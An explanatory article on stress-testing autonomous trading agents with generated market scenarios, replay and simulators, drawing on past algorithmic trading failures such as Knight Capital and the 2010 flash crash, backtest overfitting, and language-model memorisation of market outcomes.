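# Generated market scenarios as stress tests for autonomous trading agents

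## What is a generated market scenario, and what does it test?

A generated market scenario is an artificial sequence of prices, orders or news used to test how a trading agent behaves before it trades with real money. A trading agent is software that decides on and places orders without a person approving each one. The scenario might be a crash, a day on which most buyers vanish, or a market that someone is manipulating. Such days are rare in recorded data, so researchers create them. Some use generators, which are statistical models (usually neural networks) that learn from market data to produce similar data. Others build agent-based simulations, in which many simulated traders jointly set the price, or use an adversary, an algorithm that searches for conditions in which the agent does badly. How reliably a passed test indicates that the agent is safe in a real market depends on the scenarios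 and on how the artificial market responds to the agent's own orders.

### Three kinds of trading agent

The oldest kind of trading agent follows fixed rules. A programmer writes down when to buy, when to sell and how much, and the software reads only the numbers those rules use. The US retail broker Robinhood (2026) gave the familiar example of a mean-reversion strategy in the statement that launched its agent service. Such a strategy buys stocks that have fallen unusually far and sells them once they return to their average. Anyone who can read the code can work out what the program will do at a given price, but it is harder to work out what the market will look like afterwards.

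An agent of the second kind learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. It typically observes a row of numbers (recent returns, the state of the market, its own holdings) and picks from a menu of actions, such as buying, selling or waiting. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, give the standard objective. The agent looks for the policy, meaning the rule from observations to actions, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

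E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … + γᵀR_T]

R is the reward at each step up to the last one, T. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. One common reward is the return divided by volatility, the typical size of price moves. A 2% gain earns a reward of 2 when volatility is 1%, but only 0.5 when volatility is 4%. Aldridge and colleagues say that this scaling cuts the agent's exposure as volatility rises. But volatility is usually estimated from recent returns, so the estimate may still be low in the opening minutes of a crash. The developer can't tell from the code what the agent will do then, and has to run it to find out.

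The newest agents run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, and take instructions in ordinary English. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides these agents into perception, memory, reasoning and execution components. The agent works in a loop in which it takes in prices, news and sometimes images of charts, retrieves what it stored earlier, reasons about what to do, sends an order and learns the result. FinMem, a research system that Aldridge and colleagues describe, stores daily news in a shallow layer of memory, quarterly reports in a middle layer and annual reports in a deep one, and has a profile that sets its tolerance for risk.

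What a language-model agent can see and do also depends on its connections. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* lists cash balances, positions, past transactions and available margin (roughly, room to borrow) among the account data a connected AI can access. What a test has to supply therefore depends on the agent. A series of prices is enough to test a mean-reversion rule, but an agent that reads the news also needs headlines, because a 10% fall without any would be a very odd event.

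### How orders make a price

On most stock exchanges, prices are set through a limit order book, a list of waiting buy and sell orders ranked by price and then by arrival time. A limit order specifies the worst price the trader will accept and waits in the book until someone is willing to trade at that price. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately against the best waiting orders. Suppose a stock's book has three price levels on each side, and an agent sends a market order to sell 300 shares.

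| Waiting orders | Price | Shares before | Shares after |
|---|---|---|---|
| To sell | $50.30 | 600 | 600 |
| To sell | $50.20 | 400 | 400 |
| To sell | $50.10 | 200 | 200 |
| To buy | $50.00 | 200 | 0 |
| To buy | $49.90 | 400 | 300 |
| To buy | $49.80 | 600 | 600 |

The first 200 shares sell at $50.00, which fills every buy order at that price, and the other 100 sell at $49.90. The seller receives $14,990, or about $49.97 a share. The highest price any buyer now offers is $49.90, so the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, has doubled from 10 cents to 20. The order itself lowered the price, an effect called market impact, even though nothing happened to the company.

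If every level is cut to a tenth of its size, the buyers want only 120 shares in total, so the same order clears all three levels and leaves the agent with 180 shares to sell to any buyers who appear at lower prices. A regime shift is a lasting change in how a market behaves, such as a move from deep to thin liquidity or from calm to high volatility. An agent with rules or habits suited to the deep book may keep sending 300-share orders into the thin one.

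Extreme moves also happen far more often than they would under a normal distribution, or bell curve, a pattern statisticians call fat tails. If daily returns followed a bell curve, a fall of five standard deviations would happen about once in 14,000 years of trading, but stock indices have had several in the past fifty years. Fat tails and the clustering of volatile days are both stylised facts of finance, meaning statistical regularities that researchers find in most markets.

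The usual measure of damage to an account is drawdown, the fall in a portfolio's value from its highest point so far. An account that grows from $100,000 to $120,000 and then falls to $90,000 has a drawdown of 25%, although its owner has lost only 10% of the original stake.

### Four places to test an agent

Replay, which traders usually call a backtest, runs the agent on recorded market data. The recording does not respond to the agent's trades. If the agent sells 300 shares into the book above, the next line of the recording may still show buyers for 200 shares at $50.00, because nobody sold to them on the day, and the agent can sell to the same buyers again. Developers have to add trading costs to the replay themselves. Xia and colleagues examined 80 systems that produce tradable actions and have results from backtests, simulations, benchmarks or live trading. They found explicit transaction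 costs in the reports on 47 of them.

A generated price path is an artificial series of prices used in place of recorded ones. The developer can test the agent on a thousand crashes instead of three, and the agent cannot have memorised any of them. But the agent's orders still don't affect the path, so it can sell any amount at $50.00, just as it could in replay.

In a reactive simulator, the agent's orders change what happens next. After the 200 shares of demand disappear from the book, new buyers might refill the $50.00 level, or the remaining buyers might lower their bids to $49.80. The simulator determines the response using a rule or model that somebody built. If that rule or model understates the effect of the agent's orders, the agent will look safer than it is.

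Small live trading puts the agent on a real exchange with little money, where the market's reaction is real. But the developer gets only that week's conditions, and an order for 10 shares would raise the best price in the book, so it reveals little about an order for 300.

People can skip most of this. In one example from Robinhood's launch statement, a trader backtests a mean-reversion strategy and then deploys it in the live market, with no step in between.

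### The parts of a stress test

A stress test needs a scenario, an agent, a failure criterion and a verdict. In a hypothetical test, a generator produces 1,000 variants of a scenario in which a stock falls 8% in twenty minutes while the order book thins to a tenth of its usual depth. The agent starts each run with the same holdings and instructions, and fails if its drawdown exceeds 15%. Its developer decided beforehand to tolerate ten failures. The agent fails twelve runs, so the verdict is that it does not go live.

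"The agent" here has to mean one exact configuration of model, instructions, tools and trading limits. Robinhood's customers can choose between OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). A customer who switches models has a new agent, and the earlier test result no longer applies. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so a single run through a scenario is weak evidence of how the agent behaves in it.

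An agent can also fail a test without losing money. Robinhood warns that agents can misinterpret instructions, act on outdated information or prove difficult to stop in real time. A tester can turn each of these into a failure criterion. For example, the tester can send a stop instruction in the middle of a simulated crash and count the orders the agent places afterward. An agent that ignores its trading limit should fail such a test even if it makes money.

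Whether the test result carries over to a real market depends on three further things. One is fidelity, or how closely the generated data match real data on stated measures, such as the fatness of the tails. If the match is poor, an agent can pass by exploiting a pattern that real markets don't have, or fail for a reason that would never arise in them.

Coverage is the share of possible market conditions that a set of scenarios includes. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because nobody has a full list of those conditions. Coverage can also conflict with fidelity, which is how closely the scenarios resemble the generator's data. A generator that perfectly imitates ten calm years would score very high on fidelity but might never produce a crash.

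The last requirement is that the artificial market react to the agent's orders roughly as a real one would. This hardly matters for someone trading ten shares at a time, but it may be the most important thing for the simulator to get right when a fund is selling a large holding through a metaorder, a big order carried out as a series of small ones.

### How far agents trade real money in late 2026

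Customers of retail brokers have gone further with language-model agents than most professionals. On 27 May 2026, Robinhood opened its platform to outside agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. The customer puts money into a separate account, and the agent can trade with it without the customer's input on each order. The technology news site The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. Roberts reports that the number had passed 150,000 by late September, and that Robinhood was adding built-in agents that need no technical skill and offering them to all of its roughly 29 million customers. An agent can check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold, or run a strategy overnight. Roberts also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a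 day. That would be around 200 per account, so the count probably includes requests for data as well as trades.

Robinhood customers hold relatively little money in agentic accounts so far. Chief executive Vlad Tenev said on the October earnings call that these accounts held more than $250 million, according to a Chinese-language transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That was about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the company's platform. In July, Robinhood vice president Abhishek Fatehpuria told The Information that customers were largely experimenting, that some were pitting agents against each other, and that some seemed to want them mainly for research.

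Robinhood lets customers cap how much an agent can trade at a time. It says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the outside agents customers connect, so any stress testing is up to the customer or whoever built the agent.

Roberts names eToro, Public and Coinbase as other firms that let customers connect their own agents. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* adds Webull and notes that the older brokers Schwab and E*TRADE are missing from the list. At Interactive Brokers, the AI drafts an instruction, but the client reviews and submits every order, so the software advises on trades and is not a trading agent in the sense used here. Robinhood customers who turn on the optional confirmation step have much the same arrangement.

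Institutional traders are more doubtful. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that in November they called agentic trading "a long way off", citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. A week later, Lyudvig (2026) reported in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* that nearly half of surveyed capital-markets firms had generative AI in production, though with little autonomy. The doubts concern the new kind of agent. Fixed-rule algorithms have placed orders for large institutions for decades without anyone approving each one, and most of the well-documented accidents involved these algorithms.

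## How have trading algorithms failed, and what would a test have needed to contain?

The best-known accidents fall into two groups. In the first, which includes Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, someone installed software incorrectly or entered a wrong number, and an algorithm then traded on the mistake in an ordinary market. The second group includes August 2007, the flash crash of 2010, and the disruptions in US government bonds in 2014 and cryptocurrency in 2025. In these cases most of the programs seem to have worked as designed, and the trouble came from how they affected one another. A generated crash is a sensible test for the second kind of accident but nearly useless for the first.

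### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send ten orders for 100 each. It had to keep count so that it stopped at 1,000.

Power Peg, an old function in the router, once had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders when the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter elsewhere and never checked whether Power Peg still worked. If switched on after that, it would have kept sending child orders after the customer's order was full. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement in which the US Securities and Exchange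 Commission set out its findings, describes what happened next. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that used to switch on Power Peg. Knight began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

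Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff didn't generally read messages of that type. When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. While the router was still trading, Knight's technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those as well.

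In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold short (sold without owning) $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

Several controls might have limited the loss. The account that collected the stray positions had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. The main risk monitor sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to memorize them. The monitor also fell behind when trading was heavy.

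Knight could have tested its new code against a thousand generated crashes without finding the defect, because the new code worked and the defect was on a server that didn't have it. A useful test would have sent one small flagged order through each of the eight servers and counted the shares that came out. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have averted the episode, and noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

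A market scenario could still have exposed the problems with monitoring. A simulated flood of trades would have shown that the risk monitor fell behind, and a drill during it would have shown that nobody had clear instructions on when to disconnect the router. The scenario would have had to run on the firm's whole trading system, including its staff, not just on the algorithm.

Knight had reviewed its controls the year before, but according to the SEC, it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

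### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup's London office wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. *All fingers and thumbs*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, mentions that it was a public holiday in Britain. The trader typed the basket's value into the field for the number of units, according to The Trade's *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*. The order system built a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. Dividing $444 billion by 58 million units suggests that each unit was worth about $7,650, so the order was more than 7,000 times too large.

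According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the controls blocked $255 billion of the basket but let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order. The FCA found no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket, and the trader could dismiss a pop-up alert without reading all the warnings in it.

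The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined it a further £33.9 million, partly for breaching that regulator's rules on algorithmic trading (*Final Notice*, 2024).

The selling algorithm seems to have worked as intended, so testing it on generated days with a correctly sized order would not have revealed the cause of this accident. Developers needed to test the order form and the limits behind it by entering an absurdly large order and checking that the limits blocked all of it. The limits blocked 57% of the mistaken order, but the remaining 43% was still worth a large amount.

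This test is more urgent for a language-model agent, because the agent fills in the order form itself. If it is told to sell $58 million of shares, it has to enter a number in a field that may be in dollars, shares or units. A developer can check whether it enters the right number without building an artificial market, by giving it the same instruction with several order forms that use different units and reading what it submits.

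### The flash crash, 6 May 2010

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published the official account in 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records. Markets were already volatile that day, with bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, so selling them protects shareholders against a fall in share prices.

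The fund's program carried out this metaorder by aiming to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". If the market traded V contracts in one minute, then, the program's target for the next was

A = 0.09 × V

The rule is less cautious than it sounds. It sells more when the market is busy, but volume is a poor measure of how much people want to buy. When one fast trader sells a contract to a second, who sells it to a third, volume rises by two and nobody outside the group has bought anything. For every hundred contracts traded this way, the rule required the program to sell nine more.

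High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell many times a second, were among the first buyers. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. They then passed some 27,000 contracts back and forth in what the regulators called "hot potato" trading. By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes.

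At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. People and programs could still enter orders during the pause, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to recover.

Individual shares kept falling for longer. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets had been buying E-minis and selling shares, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, which test designers could easily forget to include. An agent that bought a share for almost nothing and sold it after the rebound would have ended up short, because the exchanges would have cancelled the purchase but not the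 sale.

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They sorted the accounts by behaviour and identified 16 high-frequency traders and a larger group of slower market makers, who also bought and sold all day and kept their holdings small. Together these two groups never held more than about 6,000 contracts, while the fund was trying to sell 75,000.

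They also compared each group's trading, second by second, with changes in the price. The market makers' pattern changed during the crash, but the high-frequency traders' pattern was the same as on the three days before. The high-frequency result is more awkward for a tester, because someone who tested any one of the sixteen programs alone on a recording of 5 May would have seen the same behaviour as in the crash on 6 May and had no reason to object to it.

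### Who caused the 2010 crash?

The regulators identified the fund's program as the trigger. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected the day after the report came out, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of volume on the day of the crash and that the fund made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The fund did more than half of its selling while prices were rising again. The fund manager, Waddell & Reed, had already denied disrupting the market, as reported in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*.

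CME's last point is consistent with the regulators' figures, which show that 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at the low. The 5% figure weakens the official account more but doesn't disprove it, because a seller can exhaust the nearest buyers early and leave others to do most of the selling in the worst minutes. CME also had a reason to defend its customer and its market.

Other researchers disagreed about more basic facts. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data company Nanex argued that the fund never sent orders that would trade immediately. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the fund's own trades, found that about half were market orders. They also suggested that the usual link between the E-mini and the main S&P 500 exchange-traded fund may have broken down. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found abnormal order flow in the hours before the crash, which would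 make the fund's order more of a final trigger.

In 2015 the US authorities named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. They accused him of spoofing the market on 6 May 2010 and other days. Spoofing means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them. His guilty plea in 2016 established that he had spoofed the market, but not that the crash would have been smaller without him.

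The dispute affects what a test would have needed to contain. If the regulators were right, the fund's developers could have found the danger by running their program in a reactive simulator with a thin order book. If CME was right, other traders produced most of the collapse, and a simulator with one large seller would have missed that part. On either account, the program was flawed because it had no price below which it would stop selling. Any generated path with a steep fall and heavy volume would have shown the program selling all the way down.

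### The quantitative funds, August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the world's most successful hedge funds lost between 5% and 30% of their value while the broader stock market was fairly calm. These funds used computer models to hold positions in hundreds of stocks at once, buying some and selling others short in equal amounts so that gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market would roughly cancel out.

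The funds don't publish their trades. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple strategy of the same type and looked at how it would have done. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. The amount it holds of each share is

w = −(r − m) / N

where r is that share's return on the previous day, m is the average return of all the shares and N is the number of shares. With three shares that returned +3%, 0% and −3%, the average is zero. The strategy sells the first one short, ignores the second and buys the same amount of the third. It makes money if the prices move back towards each other and loses on both sides if they keep going.

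The strategy had become less profitable as more money went into the same trades. Its average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. Funds could make up the difference with borrowed money. Khandani and Lo assumed leverage of 8 to 1, so each $1 of investors' money supported $4 of shares bought and $4 sold short. The table applies their simulated returns to an account that held $100 at Monday's close.

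| Day | Return before leverage | Return with 8:1 leverage | Account at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95.36 |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | $84.56 |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | $74.89 |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | $92.62 |

Over the first three days the strategy lost 7.6 times what its normal variation would suggest, yet the S&P 500 rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday. Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund with a similar portfolio had to close its positions quickly, perhaps because it needed cash after losses on mortgages. It sold the shares it owned and bought back those it had sold short, which pushed prices against every fund with the same positions. Those funds then reduced their own positions, pushing prices further in the same direction.

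A loss limit that makes sense for one account can do harm when many accounts with the same holdings use it. A maximum drawdown of 15% would have left the account in the table worse off. The account was down 15.4% at Wednesday's close, so it would have had to start selling after that and would have ended with at most $84.56 instead of $92.62. Its selling would also have added to Thursday's losses at other funds.

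Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, a follow-up with the same main title, used records of individual trades to look for the start of the selling. They found signs of a short burst on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 am, and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until about 1 pm. They also simulated a trader who supplies liquidity by buying shares that have just fallen and selling those that have just risen, holding each position for five minutes. That trader lost money on 6 and 7 August and far more on the 8th. They suspect that real firms trading this way cut back on the 8th because of the earlier losses. Unlike an exchange's designated market makers, hedge funds had no duty to keep trading.

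Khandani and Lo repeatedly warn that all this evidence is indirect. They had no access to the funds' records and couldn't say who sold first or why. But the Friday rebound fits their explanation well, because a permanent change in the shares' value would not have reversed in a day.

Replaying the previous major hedge-fund crisis would have made the same strategy look safe. The strategy showed no discernible effect from the turmoil of August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. By 2007 many more funds held similar shares and probably used more leverage, which a tester could not have learned from 1998 prices. To find the danger, a test needed to include other funds with overlapping portfolios, borrowed money and limits on their losses.

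### Treasury bonds in 2014 and cryptocurrency in 2025

On 15 October 2014, the prices of US government bonds, which trade in one of the deepest markets in the world, jumped and fell back within minutes for no obvious reason. The yield on the ten-year bond, which falls when the price rises, moved over a range of 37 basis points (0.37 percentage points) that day but closed only 6 basis points below where it had opened. The sharpest swing came in the twelve minutes after 9:33 a.m.

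*The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report by the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC, "did not reveal a clear, single cause" of that day's volatility, as quoted by the law firm Proskauer. The Center for Financial Stability's *Regulators Issue Joint Staff Report on Volatility in Treasury Markets* lists the contributing factors as changes in investors' positions and in their sentiment about global risk, a thinner order book, and shifts in order flow and the supply of liquidity.

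That leaves a tester with little to copy, because there was no faulty program to repair and no giant order to replay. A tester could use a reactive simulator to put an agent into an order book that thins out within minutes and refills soon afterwards, and see whether the agent buys at the top of the spike. It is harder to know whether a simulation would produce such a spike unprompted, because investigators who had the real data couldn't say what had set it off.

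President Trump's threat of an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods triggered the crypto crash of 10 October 2025. Within a day, exchanges had closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions, according to the data firm CoinGlass.

If a trader puts up $10,000 to hold $100,000 of bitcoin, a 10% fall would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange automatically sells the position shortly before that point. This forced sale pushes the price down towards the level at which the next trader's deposit runs out. Because the exchange's program makes these sales, an agent can lose its position without making any decision. Some exchanges also closed profitable positions that day to cover losses elsewhere, which could leave an agent that had balanced its trades with only the losing ones.

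A generated price path would show how a sudden fall affects the agent's own deposit, but not how far the price would fall, because that depends on how many other traders have borrowed and at which prices the exchange will liquidate their positions.

### Which tests would have exposed which failures?

The table gives a judgement for each case. "Yes" means a well-built test of that type could have exposed the main danger beforehand, and "partly" means it could have exposed one weakness or some of the damage. The last column covers ordinary software testing, installation checks and attempts to get bad orders past the controls.

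| Case | Trigger | What spread the damage | Generated price path | Reactive simulator | Agent-based simulation | Software and control tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative funds, 2007 | Probably a large fund selling out | Similar portfolios, leverage, loss limits | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Disputed; regulators named one sell program | Rapid resale, vanishing buy orders, trading between markets | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
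| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code on one of eight servers | No working counter, unenforced limits, a mistaken repair | No | No | No | Yes |
| Treasury bonds, 2014 | No single cause found | Thin order book, changes in order flow | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Value typed into the units field | No hard block, an alert the trader could dismiss | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cryptocurrency, 2025 | Tariff threat | Forced sales of leveraged positions | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |

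The price paths are not marked "yes" because they leave out the other traders. A developer in 2006 could have generated three days on which falling shares kept falling, and the strategy would have lost money. But the recorded data gave the developer very little reason to expect such days. With a reactive simulator, the fund could have measured the market impact of its own sales, but it would still have had to guess how much its competitors would sell at the same time.

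The "yes" entries for agent-based simulation are generous. Researchers have since built simulations that recreate flash crashes, but they knew what they were trying to recreate. To foresee August 2007, a tester would have had to give the simulated funds roughly the right leverage and overlap in holdings, which the real funds kept secret from one another. Khandani and Lo came to think that even people directly involved may not have known how crowded the trade was. A simulation with five such funds might show a few hours of losses and one with fifty might show a collapse, and the tester would have no good way to choose between them.

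The software tests are much cheaper, and in two of the six cases only they would have caught the problem. A firm that spends its whole testing budget on artificial crashes may never test for an oversized order or a forgotten server. It also has to keep the artificial data out of live trading. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight used test data in a weekend test of its recovery systems. One of its trading desks was still using that data to produce quotes when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

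## Why is testing on past data or in live markets not enough?

Replaying past data is the easiest way to put an agent through a crisis, and the data are real. A recording of 6 May 2010 includes the selling that spread from futures to shares, the five-second pause and the trades at absurd prices, even if nobody using it understands how one led to another. The builder of an artificial market has to think of such links or hope that a generator has learned them. Replay also lets two developers test different agents on exactly the same minutes of trading. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replays recorded order books from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In its early results, a language-model agent that traded actively lost heavily, while a simple rule that allowed for fees could stay profitable.

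Past data contains few crises. The first release of PredictionMarketBench has four episodes, all from January 2026. Stock markets have a much longer record, but every tester draws on the same few crashes, and the record shows only one outcome for each. In the 2010 flash crash, most prices were back to normal within the hour, so no recording shows what an agent would have done if buyers had stayed away until the next morning. A strategy can also survive one crisis unharmed and fail in the next, as quantitative funds found in 2007. Recordings also don't respond to the agent's orders.

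### How a worthless strategy passes

Most developers test more than one version of an agent. They change a threshold or rewrite the instructions, run the replay again and keep the version that did best. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates how misleading this can be. It measures performance with the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the volatility of those returns. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 is good.

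Suppose a developer tries N independent strategies on y years of data, and none of them has any skill, so that each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. If returns follow a bell curve, the best of the N will show a Sharpe ratio of about

(1/√y) × [(1 − g) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + g × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here g is about 0.577 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant) and e is about 2.718. Z⁻¹ turns a probability into a point on the bell curve. For example, Z⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of values fall below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the average. With ten strategies and one year of data, the formula gives 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79, or 1.57.

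| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Best Sharpe ratio, five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

More data helps, but slowly. A developer who tests 45 worthless strategies on five years of prices can expect one to look good, but its expected Sharpe ratio on later prices is still zero.

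Bailey and colleagues also searched for a trading strategy in an invented price series, a random walk of 1,000 days with no pattern in it. They tried 8,800 combinations of which day of the month to buy or sell, how long to hold and when to cut a loss. The best combination had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that did not account for the other 8,799 attempts put the chance that the strategy was worthless at under 1%.

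The same thing happens when the aim is safety. Suppose a developer has recordings of three crashes, and each version of an agent has a 50% chance of surviving any given crash by luck. On average, one version in eight will survive all three. If the developer tries 20 versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or 93%. Holding back one crash for a final check helps only until the developer sees the result and changes the agent. A generator can at least supply new crashes for the next check.

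Language models make the search for strategies much faster. *VST* (2026), a study of automated strategy discovery, selected 20 portfolios from 852 candidates. All 20 had Sharpe ratios between 1.50 and 1.98 on the data used for development, but their median on later, held-back data was 0.71. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the whole selection, since all 20 beat the study's benchmark for the best of 852 random attempts, but the study warns that even 0.71 may be too high. According to *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), published results from systems in which language models invent trading strategies are apparently never corrected for the number of strategies tried.

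### Agents that have read about the crash

A language model can also pass a historical test because its training data included the outcome. An agent tested on March 2020 may have been trained on thousands of articles reporting that US shares hit bottom on the 23rd and then rose sharply. If it buys on the 24th, the tester can't tell whether it judged the market well or remembered the rebound.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested how much economic and market data GPT-4o had memorized by giving it only the name of a figure and a date, and asking for the value. The model's training data end in October 2023. Its answers for the US unemployment rate were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months before that cutoff and 0.26 points for later months. It also gave the exact level of the S&P 500 on some dates.

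Telling GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 didn't work. Asked whether economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, it was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later quarters before its real training cutoff. It was right for 40% of quarters after that cutoff, although there were only about five of them.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a tester can't fix this by studying the model's answers more closely, because a correct forecast could come from skill or from memory. A wrong forecast could be a real error, or the model could be imitating someone who doesn't know the outcome. Training a model to forget leaves the same ambiguity, since the model may only learn to stop outputting information it still stores.

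A model can remember the unemployment rate without trading on it. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured trading returns directly. It ran five published agents, all using GPT-4o, on Nasdaq-100 shares in two six-month periods, one in 2021 and the other in 2024, after the model's training cutoff. The market rose by almost the same amount in both, 13.79% and 13.35%, but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period. With only one pair of periods, something other than memory could account for part of the drop. Another experiment altered what the agents saw, for example by removing earnings reports or replacing real prices with random ones. The agents kept the same prediction 69% to 82% of the time. Some of the changes may not have warranted a new prediction, but an agent that barely reacts to its inputs is poorly suited to market conditions it hasn't seen before.

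### Hiding the names and dates

Testers can replace company names and dates with placeholders to stop an agent from recalling what happened, but this also removes useful information. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company that lays off 10,000 people. That sounds bad for a struggling retailer but may be good news at a profitable technology firm, and the masked sentence is the same for both. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini predict credit downgrades from earnings calls held after its training cutoff. The model couldn't have remembered the outcomes, but it still did worse when the calls were masked. A drop in performance after masking therefore doesn't prove that an agent had been relying on memory. The researchers also found little sign of memory in the model's predictions for calls before the cutoff, so memorisation doesn't spoil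 every historical test.

The other drawback of masking is that a model can still identify the company and the date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o earnings calls with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. It identified the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call. It also identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen, and the correct quarter and year, from one page of talk about backlogs and showrooms.

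KTD-Fin, the benchmark in *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reduces both problems by leaving out all text. It replays trading in the 300 large Chinese companies in the CSI 300 index. An agent starts with a million yuan and sees only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. The benchmark can hide names, dates, both or neither. The software also translates every data request and reply, so the agent never sees a real name when both are hidden.

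To test the masking, the researchers asked ten language models to identify 200 combinations of stock and date from the disguised data. The best model had the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, compared with about 1.7% for five random picks from 300 stocks, so a little information gets through. But no model got both the stock (in five guesses) and the date (within seven trading days) more than 1.5% of the time.

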